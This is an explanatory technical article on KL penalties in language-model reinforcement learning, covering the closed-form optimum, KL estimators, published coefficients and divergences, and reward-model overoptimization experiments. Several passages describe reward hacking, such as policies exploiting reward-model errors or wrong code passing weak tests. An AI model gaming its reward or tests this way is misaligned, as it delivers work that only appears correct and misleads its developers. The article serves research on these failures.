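# KL penalties in language-model reinforcement learning: how much divergence is spent, why reasoning models dropped the penalty, and whether reward hacking followed

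## What does a KL penalty do, and how is the divergence measured?

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that discourages the model from moving away from an earlier version of itself. It is used in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each one, and shifts toward the kind of answer that scored well. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took the penalty from earlier work on smaller generative models when they first trained language models on human judgments. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most training on human feedback still uses it in 2026. He notes in *Lecture 10* that recipes for reasoning models,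 which learn from automatically checked answers, have often dropped it.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a complete response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, written π(y|x) and called the policy in reinforcement learning. A reward function r(x,y) assigns each response a number. Each training step draws a batch of responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

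In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which predicts people's preferences. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs on labelers' choices of the best of four continuations of a passage. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs of summaries instead, with a training loss that shrinks as the reward model scores the preferred summary further above the other. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new responses without human labelers.

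Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models. In that report, the program for grade-school math problems extracts the final number from the response, compares it with the answer key, and gives a reward of 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other verifiers in use, including unit tests for code, proof checkers, database lookups and game outcomes.

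Both kinds of score are proxies. Developers want a good summary or a correct program (the true reward), but they train on a network's guess at a preference or the result of a test suite (the proxy reward). Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls, or when a response receives reward without doing the task. This can be text that exploits a reward model's mistakes or a wrong answer that passes a verifier's check, such as incorrect code that passes inadequate tests.

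### The objective and its optimum

The KL-regularized objective has the same form for RLHF and RLVR, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, and only the source of r differs. For each prompt, training seeks the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

Both averages are over responses generated by the policy. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning started. With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in nats, and the KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. Because the average is over the policy's own responses, the penalty is large where the policy often generates responses that the reference rarely would. A response that the policy has stopped generating adds almost nothing directly, and affects the penalty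 only because its probability has moved to other responses.

The best policy under this objective has a closed form, and the derivation takes three steps. Since both terms are averages over the same responses, they combine into one:

E[r] − β · E[ln(π / π_ref)] = −β · E[ln(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)))].

The expression π_ref · exp(r/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its own sum over all responses, Z(x), makes it one. Call the result π*. The objective then becomes

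−β · KL(π‖π*) + β · ln Z(x).

Nothing in Z(x) depends on π, so the only thing left to do is make KL(π‖π*) as small as possible. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Hence the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof in this form and notes that the optimum is unique. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior.

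A small example shows how strongly β affects the optimal policy. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 99. The optimal policy multiplies those odds by exp(1/β). At β = 1 the factor is 2.7 and accuracy rises only to 2.7%. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and accuracy rises to 99.6%. All accepted responses, including wrong ones the verifier accepts by mistake, keep the same relative proportions as in the reference policy because their probabilities are scaled by the same factor.

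Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. With Tulu 3's reward of 10, a β of 0.1 is equivalent to a β of 0.01 with a reward of 1. Ziegler and colleagues used a different scale, normalizing their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the reference policy.

If β is zero, the formula no longer applies and the objective is reward alone. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the top texts if several tie. They stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, because the objective includes no reward for variety. A verifier creates a huge number of ties because every accepted response earns the same reward. Under reward alone, a policy that spreads over all accepted responses scores the same as one that always repeats a single accepted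 response. With a very small positive β, the optimal policy produces accepted responses in the same relative proportions as the reference model.

A training run does not necessarily reach the optimum of this objective. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum on a small test task and found that their policy was well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. Commonly used algorithms also optimize approximations of the objective.

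### Nats per response and nats per token

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. KL per response is the average of that sum across responses, and KL per token also divides by response length. Papers and training logs report either one, often labeled only "KL", and the two values can differ greatly for long responses.

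A per-token divergence can't be compared with another figure unless the response length is known. If a policy diverges from its reference by 0.01 nats per token, the total over a 200-token answer is 2 nats, so a typical response is about seven times as probable under the policy as under the reference. Over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, the total is 100 nats, a factor of roughly 10⁴³. If the objective subtracts β = 0.01 for each nat summed over the whole response, the penalty is 0.02 for the short answer and 1 for the long one. In a recipe that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the longer response's penalty would cancel that reward entirely.

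Early RLHF work had the reverse pattern, with a small total divergence but a high rate per token. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the total at 6 nats for one task and 10 for another, both far below 100. Their policy wrote continuations of only 24 tokens, so the rates were 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, or 25 and 42 times the rate in the example above.

### Estimating the divergence, and where the penalty goes

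Computing the KL divergence between two language models exactly would require a sum over every possible response, which *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes as intractable. Training code estimates it from the responses it has already sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out the three estimators that most code still uses. Write u for the ratio π_ref/π at a sampled token:

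- k1 = −ln u. This is the log ratio itself, correct on average but noisy, and negative for many samples.
- k2 = ½(ln u)². It is never negative and much less noisy, but slightly wrong on average.
- k3 = (u − 1) − ln u. It is never negative and is also correct on average.

k3 adds u − 1 to k1. This term averages to exactly zero over samples from the policy, so it changes the noise but not the mean. Schulman compared the three estimators on a pair of bell curves. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2 was off by only 0.2% on average. When the true divergence was 0.5 nats, k1 was only slightly noisier than the others (2 times the true value, against about 1.7), but k2's average error had grown to 25%. k3 is therefore much less noisy than k1 when the two distributions nearly agree, as they probably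 do for most tokens in a language model's output. k1 and k3 are guaranteed to be correct on average only for samples from the current policy, and training often uses samples from a slightly older copy.

Developers put the estimate in one of two places. RLHF traditionally subtracts it from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each token gets its own penalty, β times its log ratio, and the reward model's score is added once, at the end of the response. The optimizer, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), treats the difference like any other reward. PPO trains an additional network to predict how much more reward a partial response will receive.

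The alternative is to put the penalty directly into the loss, which training differentiates to update the weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) made this common with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that omits PPO's prediction network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response is assigned the result, called the advantage. A KL penalty inside the reward would get mixed into those group statistics, so GRPO keeps it separate. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mixing changes what the algorithm optimizes. GRPO estimates the penalty with k3 at each token and averages it over the length of the response, so the KL term in its objective is a per-token figure.

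*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that a KL estimator with the correct average can still produce the wrong gradient, depending on where it is placed. If two recipes place it differently, a β of 0.05 may weight a different quantity in each, even when their rewards share a scale.

### How much is a nat?

A divergence such as 10 nats is easier to interpret when compared with the divergence needed to make a policy do something every time. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of response with probability p, and a new policy produces only that kind, keeping those responses in the same relative proportions. Korbak and colleagues describe policies of this type, such as one that never writes a curse word. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as probable as before, so the log ratio is ln(1/p) for all of them, and so is the divergence. No policy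 that always shows the behavior can have a smaller divergence. The minimum is 4.6 nats for a behavior with p = 0.01 and 13.8 nats for one with p = 10⁻⁶. Making the one-in-a-million behavior appear half the time requires at least 6.2 nats.

The divergence needed to make a rare behavior routine grows with the logarithm of its rarity, so a behavior a million times rarer needs only another 13.8 nats. The 100 nats in the long-reasoning example are in principle enough to make almost any behavior routine. But thousands of small shifts in wording and layout would add up to the same total, so the total alone can't be used to tell whether a run has acquired a strange behavior.

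The other comparison is with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Many papers have given its divergence from the reference as exactly ln n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this expression is an upper bound and can be far above the true divergence. The bound is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. To reach the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed on their sentiment task, best-of-n would need at least 60,000 samples per prompt.

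Beirami and colleagues show how loose the formula can be with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one of which earns the reward. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, because the model already produces the rewarded output with probability p = ½. The same limit applies to a verifier that accepts half of the reference's responses, since further samples add neither reward nor divergence once best-of-n has found an accepted response. The formula is nearly exact when every response is individually improbable and a reward model gives each a different score.

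### What the penalty is for

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists stability, fluency and protection against reward hacking as reasons for the KL penalty, and Shah and colleagues add that it helps prevent the model from forgetting earlier skills. Most of these reasons fall under two purposes: keeping the text fluent and varied, and keeping the policy in the region where the proxy reward is accurate.

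A KL penalty helps keep text fluent, which matters because a reward seldom covers everything that makes text usable. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labelers to judge only style and relied on the KL term to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of the task definition. Korbak and colleagues cite losses of fluency and diversity when models are trained to maximize reward in translation, summarization, story generation and code. In his textbook, Lambert describes over-optimized models that repeat text, suddenly switch languages, produce too many special characters, or write mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

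A KL penalty helps keep the reward model's scores accurate by limiting how far the policy's responses move from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model learned from comparisons between responses, often generated by the reference policy or something close to it, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes the penalty's purpose this way. In its experiments, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences under heavy enough optimization. Divergence from the reference is a rough measure of how far the reward model is extrapolating.

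This second reason applies only partly to RLVR. A program that compares a final number with an answer key is no less accurate when the reasoning before that number looks unlike the reference policy's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* concludes that RLVR removes the problem of a flawed reward model, and that the only remaining failure is responses that pass the check without being correct. A KL penalty gives less protection against such responses if the reference policy already produces them often. A policy that always games a weak test suite must diverge from the reference by at least 13.8 nats if the reference did so once in a million responses, but possibly by only 4.6 nats if it did so once in a hundred.

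## What coefficients and final divergences did RLHF pipelines report?

RLHF papers published between 2019 and 2024 reported KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.35. Only a few also reported the divergence their policies reached, which ranged from about 2 nats per response to somewhere under 100. The first of these pipelines set a target divergence and adjusted the coefficient to reach it. Later pipelines used a fixed coefficient, and most did not report the resulting divergence.

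### Ziegler's controller

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. In their experiments on writing style they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β throughout training. Each adjustment took four steps:

1. Measure the policy's current KL divergence from the reference.
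2. Subtract the target and divide by the target. With a target of 10 nats, a reading of 11 gives an error of 0.1.
3. Clip the error to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, so that one wild reading can't move β far.
4. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1 × error.

With a target of 10 nats, a reading of 11 raises β by 1%. Readings of 15 and 50 both raise it by 2%, the largest step the rule allows. The higher β pulls the policy back toward the reference over the following updates, and β keeps rising until the divergence has come down to the target. When the divergence is below the target, the rule lowers β and lets the policy move further from the reference. β ends up at whatever value holds the policy at 10 nats, so that value doesn't have to be known in advance. At 2% per update, β doubles in 35 updates, and a style run had about 1,950 batches.

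PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements the same rule. It takes a starting coefficient, a target, and a horizon that sets how quickly β changes.

Ziegler and colleagues also set a target of 8 nats in a test task where a classifier of product reviews replaced the human labelers. They trained another model on that classifier with no penalty. Given the opening of a love story, it twice produced the same string of words, ending in "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

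A bug in the same project showed that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, while the reward determines the direction. The bug flipped the sign of the reward, and it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty in a way that kept the text close to natural language. The labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

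### Why practice went back to a fixed coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues used the controller only for style tasks. For summaries of up to 75 tokens, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and reported no final divergence for either. Lambert writes that developers who keep the penalty have generally returned to a small, fixed β. The training library TRL has deleted its adaptive controller, and the open codebase open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05.

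Lambert doesn't explain the change, but the controller has drawbacks that probably contributed to it. Someone has to choose a target in nats, and a sensible target depends on response length. This was easy when every continuation had 24 tokens, but it is much harder for an assistant whose answers range from one word to several paragraphs. The controller also pushes divergence up to the target even if the extra divergence adds no reward. If the policy already gets most of the available reward at 4 nats, a controller with a target of 10 will keep lowering β until the policy drifts the rest of the way. With a fixed β, training stops favoring further divergence once the penalty for another nat exceeds the reward it adds.

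Every run begins at zero divergence, so β falls by 2% per update until the policy gets near the target. If that takes 200 updates, β drops to less than 2% of its starting value, and the policy can also overshoot the target before the controller raises β again. The controller mainly helped by making runs with different seeds comparable, which matters more to a researcher comparing methods than to a company training one model and picking its best checkpoint.

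### What a fixed coefficient bought in summarization

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used fixed coefficients and is still the most informative source on how β relates to divergence, because it lists the KL that each of six policies reached. Three of the policies started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and trained against the same reward model. Their final divergence from the reference was 3.8 nats with β at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving the coefficient multiplied the divergence by five.

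The closed-form optimum gives a reason to expect an increase of roughly this size. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying each response's probability by exp(r/β) shifts the curve up by σ²/β without changing its width, and the divergence between the old and new curves is σ²/(2β²). Halving β should therefore quadruple the divergence. The observed factor of five supports this only roughly, because each coefficient had a single run and the runs may not have reached their optima. Still, both the calculation and the runs suggest that a coefficient of 0.05 allows well over twice as much divergence as 0.10.

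The paper's two final policies also used a β of 0.05. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended at 18.0 nats and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy at 14.0. An earlier policy with a β of 0.35 diverged by only 1.8 nats. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, so the final policies diverged by at least 0.38 and 0.29 nats per token, close to the rates in the style experiments. The paper also includes samples from a policy at 250 nats, which was trained to study what happens when optimization goes too far.

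### InstructGPT's sweep

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from summaries to general requests. They trained their InstructGPT models from GPT-3 on prompts submitted by OpenAI's customers, with responses of up to about 1,000 tokens. They used a β of 0.02, and tested this choice by training models at a range of coefficients and having people rate the outputs' overall quality from 1 to 7. Ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

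A β of 2 fails because the penalty subtracts two points of reward from a response that the policy has made only e times more probable, so the policy can hardly learn anything. The failure at zero is more informative because these runs already had a second restraint. With each reinforcement learning update, the model also took a training step on ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. This extra training didn't make up for the missing penalty.

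A second sweep tested whether the penalty could replace the other restraint, the ordinary text mixed into training. Reinforcement learning had made the models worse at some standard benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues removed the ordinary text and raised β as high as 2, a hundred times their usual value. The models still did worse on the benchmarks, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply. One likely explanation is that the penalty only counts divergence on the training prompts. Questions about a supplied passage made up less than 3% of the customer prompts, so a policy could stay close to its reference on nearly all of them and still get worse at reading comprehension.

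### A coefficient too small to matter

In Anthropic's first large RLHF project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and reported that the divergence was typically below 100. They thought the penalty had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary."

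The size of their penalty supports their view. At 100 nats, the top of the usual range, it comes to 0.1 units of reward. Their reward was the raw score of a preference model, and the difference between two responses' scores gives the predicted chance that people will prefer one to the other. A difference of 0.1 means a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%, so a barely noticeable improvement in one answer would roughly offset the whole penalty. The reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also scored in log-odds of preference, so the two coefficients are roughly comparable. There, 14 nats at a coefficient of 0.05 gave a penalty of 0.7 units, equivalent to a preference of 67% to 33%.

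Bai and colleagues also found that the preference model's score rose approximately linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The lines for models of different sizes were roughly parallel as long as the same preference model did the scoring.

Bai and colleagues explain that KL divergence has its minimum where the policy equals the reference, so for a small change in the policy it grows with the square of the change. Nobody had optimized the reference for this reward, so reward grows in proportion to the change, and therefore with the square root of the divergence. This relationship is exact in the bell-curve example, where the gain in reward is σ times the square root of twice the KL. Bai and colleagues took the straight lines as a sign that most of RLHF stays in the region of small changes, and suggested that training there may behave much like picking the best of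 several samples from the original model.

On such a curve, doubling the improvement takes four times the divergence. A coefficient β stops a policy from diverging further once the reward from one more nat falls to β. On a square-root curve, that reward is the total gain so far divided by twice the divergence. For a coefficient of 0.001 to hold a policy at 100 nats, the total gain would have to be 0.2 units, which corresponds to people preferring the trained model over the original only 55% of the time. A policy that had gained more than that would have kept diverging if training had continued. The number of training steps and the learning rate probably kept these policies below 100 nats.

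This is consistent with InstructGPT's result with a KL coefficient of zero. The two projects had different reward models, data and training lengths, and if training stops early, the policy may never diverge far enough for the penalty to be necessary.

### Chat models after InstructGPT

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used KL coefficients of 0.01 for its models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. The developers whitened the reward (rescaled it to a standard mean and spread), partly to balance it against the KL term. The paper reports no final divergence, and such a figure could leave out much of the total change, because PPO started from a model that rejection sampling had already changed. The developers used rejection sampling for the first four versions of the chat model, sampling many answers, keeping the best and training on them.

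Two other 2023 reports used similarly small values. *Baichuan 2*, on a family of open Chinese models, decayed β from 0.2 to 0.005 over 350 training iterations, which cut the penalty per nat by a factor of 40. *HelpSteer*, on a dataset for training helpful assistants, used 0.005 for its baseline RLHF model.

Coefficients had thus fallen about tenfold since the early summarization work, but policies did not necessarily move further, because the amount of reinforcement learning fell as well. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million sampled responses, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* on 1 million and InstructGPT on 256,000. *Llama 2* ran 200 to 400 iterations with 512 responses each, or about 100,000 to 200,000 in total. Its learning rate was also less than a tenth of the one Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks. With fewer and smaller steps, a policy may stay close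 to its reference under almost any coefficient.

### The same coefficient can be too small or just right

In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) trained three open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that PPO worked best with a KL coefficient of 0.2. At 0.01, PPO converged to a policy that wrote gibberish; the paper shows one example. Yet 0.01 was within the best range for InstructGPT, and Meta used it for the 7-billion-parameter *Llama 2*.

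Reward scale is an obvious possible explanation for the difference between the two coefficients, because only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum. *Llama 2* rescaled its rewards, and *SALSA* doesn't state the spread of its reward model's scores, so nobody can convert its 0.2 into *Llama 2*'s units. But scale probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *SALSA*'s rewards would need to be spread about 20 times as widely to make the coefficients equivalent, which is a lot for a model trained on pairwise preferences. The training setups differed in other ways, including a batch size of 8 in *SALSA* and 512 in *Llama 2*. *SALSA* also calls 0.2 the "initial" coefficient and used TRL, which once included an adaptive controller. If the controller was on, the coefficient could have been quite different by the end of training.

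The paper's main experiment shows that the choice of reference model also matters. It replaced the usual reference with the weight average of two separately fine-tuned models. With this reference, a coefficient of 0.01 gave the best results of all. High coefficients failed in a new way, with response lengths shrinking toward zero. An empty response has no tokens on which to measure divergence, so it incurs no penalty. The penalty favors short responses more strongly here than in ordinary RLHF because the policy starts as one of the two fine-tuned models, not their average, and so is penalized from the first step.

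*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) gives more direct evidence about reward scale. Its experiments compared policies at matched KL values, which required searching for the coefficients that produced them. Some policies were trained on a transformed reward that flattened out at high scores, so improving an already good response added little reward. These policies needed smaller coefficients to reach the same divergence as policies trained on the raw reward. The coefficients also changed with the mix of rewards, with listed values from 0.169 to 0.32 for harmlessness alone and from 0.078 to 0.168 for an equal mix of helpfulness and harmlessness.

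The formula itself also varies between papers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares AI feedback with human feedback, multiplies the KL by β and the reward by 1 − β. A β of 0.05 is therefore nearly equivalent to 0.05 in the usual formula, which leaves the reward unscaled, but a β of 0.5 is equivalent to 1, so each nat of KL offsets one unit of reward.

### The published record

In the table, "not reported" means that the paper gives no such figure with its training settings.

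| Pipeline | Year | Coefficient or target | Final KL | Unit | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 2019 | targets of 6 and 10 | held near the targets | nats per response | 24 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 2019 | 0.1 (news), 0.03 (Reddit) | not reported | – | up to 75 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, earlier policies | 2020 | 0.35, 0.10, 0.07, 0.05 | 1.8, 3.8, 9.4, 19.0 | nats per response | up to 48 |
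| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, final policies | 2020 | 0.05 | 18.0 (1.3B), 14.0 (6.7B) | nats per response | up to 48 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | 2022 | 0.02 | not reported | – | up to about 1,000 |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | 0.001 | typically below 100 | not stated, apparently nats per response | not reported |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 0.01 (7B, 13B), 0.005 (34B, 70B) | not reported | – | not reported |
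| *Baichuan 2* | 2023 | 0.2, decaying to 0.005 | not reported | – | not reported |
| *HelpSteer*, RLHF baseline | 2023 | 0.005 | not reported | – | not reported |
| Chegini and colleagues, PPO baseline | 2024 | 0.2 (initial) | not reported | – | not reported |

Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of how large these divergences are. For fairly large n, the standard formula for its divergence is close to ln n − 1, so a policy at K nats corresponds to the best of about e^(K+1) samples. The summarization policy at 3.8 nats corresponds to the best of about 120 samples, which is practical to run. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy at 14 nats corresponds to the best of 3.3 million samples for every post. Both counts are minimums, because the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. At 100 nats, the top of the range Bai and colleagues describe, n would have 44 digits.

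These equivalents compare distances, not quality, because a policy that falls short of the optimum has spent some of its nats for nothing.

Two of the eight papers in the table give divergences for particular policies, and a third gives a rough ceiling. All three are from 2022 or earlier, and recent figures are hard to find. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward against final KL on summarization and dialogue, but it compares training algorithms and doesn't describe a released assistant.

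Without final divergences, nobody can establish whether reasoning models trained with no penalty drifted further from their starting points than ordinary chat models did. The published RLHF divergences that could serve as a baseline come mostly from responses of fewer than 50 tokens. People outside the companies also can't tell whether a released chat model stopped training before or after the divergence at which its true reward peaked. It's also impossible to separate the effect of the penalty in *Llama 2* from the effect of stopping early, because *Llama 2* used held-out prompts to decide when to stop training.

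A single final figure wouldn't always answer these questions, because some pipelines reset the reference. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained a model in several rounds and measured each round's divergence from the model the previous round had produced. These figures can't simply be added. Three rounds of 10 nats each total about 30 nats if they push the policy in unrelated directions, but about 90 if they all push it the same way, because under the square-root relation the square roots of the divergences add.

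Most developers could fill these gaps with almost no extra work, because any run with a KL penalty already estimates the divergence at every step. Lambert notes that practitioners watch it during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

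## How far could a policy move before a learned reward model misled it?

In most experiments that tracked both the proxy reward and a stand-in for the true reward, the true reward rose, peaked and then fell as the policy moved away from its reference, while the proxy reward kept rising. The KL divergence at which the true reward peaked depended on the reward model, the amount of preference data used to train it, the optimization method and the policy, so no fixed number of nats separates useful optimization from overoptimization.

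### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring this curve with human labelers would take a huge number of judgments, because the effects are small and each policy needs ratings at many divergences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of people. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" model and treated its score as the true reward.
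2. They generated pairs of responses and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave 100,000 comparisons.
3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons.
4. They optimized a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded both scores as the divergence grew.

Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters. PPO ran with a KL coefficient of zero, except in the runs that tested the penalty. The starting policy's average score is set to 0, and the gold score has a variance of 1.

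One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold score was 0.48. Among 100 responses, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, its top choice was about a pothole and had a good gold score again. Results for single prompts are noisy like this, but averages over many prompts give smooth curves.

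The gold model only approximates what people want, so the experiment can't detect any error that the gold model shares with its proxies. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be correlated with one another, which could make a proxy look more reliable in this setup than it would if measured against people's actual preferences.

### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that a different formula fits each method:

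- Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data and differ between methods and reward models. The paper calls them α and β, but β already stands for the KL coefficient here. The a term gives growth with the square root of the KL, and the b term describes how that growth weakens and reverses.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The rest follows by substitution:

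| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | a²/(4b²) | e^(2a/b − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Both KL values are upper bounds, since they come from the standard formula for KL. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. It was the best of several candidates, and it can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

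Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance. Picking responses with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, and the gold score never declines.

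PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. One likely reason is that PPO training also changes the policy in ways that increase KL but affect neither score. A KL limit that is safe for best-of-n therefore can't be carried over to PPO. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO's gold score reached a higher peak.

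### Better reward models allow more divergence

With reinforcement learning, larger proxy reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a. The divergence at which the gold score peaks depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest improvement in the reward model can increase it substantially. For example, if a/b is 3, the gold score peaks at 55 nats. Reducing b by a fifth moves the peak to 245 nats and raises the peak gold score by about 70%.

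More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly than making the proxy reward model larger did. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

Policy size made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

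The formula also predicts the effect of replacing the proxy during training. If a developer splits a distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy for each, the total gain is k·R(d/k), or d · (a − b·ln d + b·ln k). The gain then peaks at k times the distance, and k² times the KL, that it would with a single proxy. This assumes that every new proxy has the same a and b and that distances add up across stages. The paper tested neither assumption.

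### The penalty worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues then trained policies with several KL coefficients, keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than the run without one, but not a higher gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved.

Theory predicts the higher proxy score. The policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence, since a policy with more reward at that divergence would score higher on the objective. A penalty discourages changes that increase KL without increasing reward, so the policy gains more proxy reward per nat. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward did not measurably improve quality.

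The penalty therefore had the same effect as ending training early. A policy trained without a penalty keeps moving along the gold curve for as long as training continues, and adding one makes it slow down and settle at a point on the same curve. A developer can get the same gold score by setting the coefficient or by stopping at the right step, but neither method raises the peak.

This is evidence against the idea that a KL penalty makes the policy learn better behavior for the same amount of change. The penalty also seems to have a drawback, because it widens the gap between proxy and gold scores, which makes the training reward a worse guide to quality. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related argument that a KL limit leaves fewer policies to choose from, but training still chooses among them using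 the same flawed reward.

Even given this finding, a developer who drops the penalty may need to stop training earlier. InstructGPT's labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with a coefficient of zero. That result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' because they compared policies at equal divergence, whereas a sweep over coefficients compares policies that have moved different distances. InstructGPT's unpenalized runs had probably passed their peak. Outside a synthetic experiment, developers can't see the gold curve during training, but a penalty at least makes the result less sensitive to the exact stopping step.

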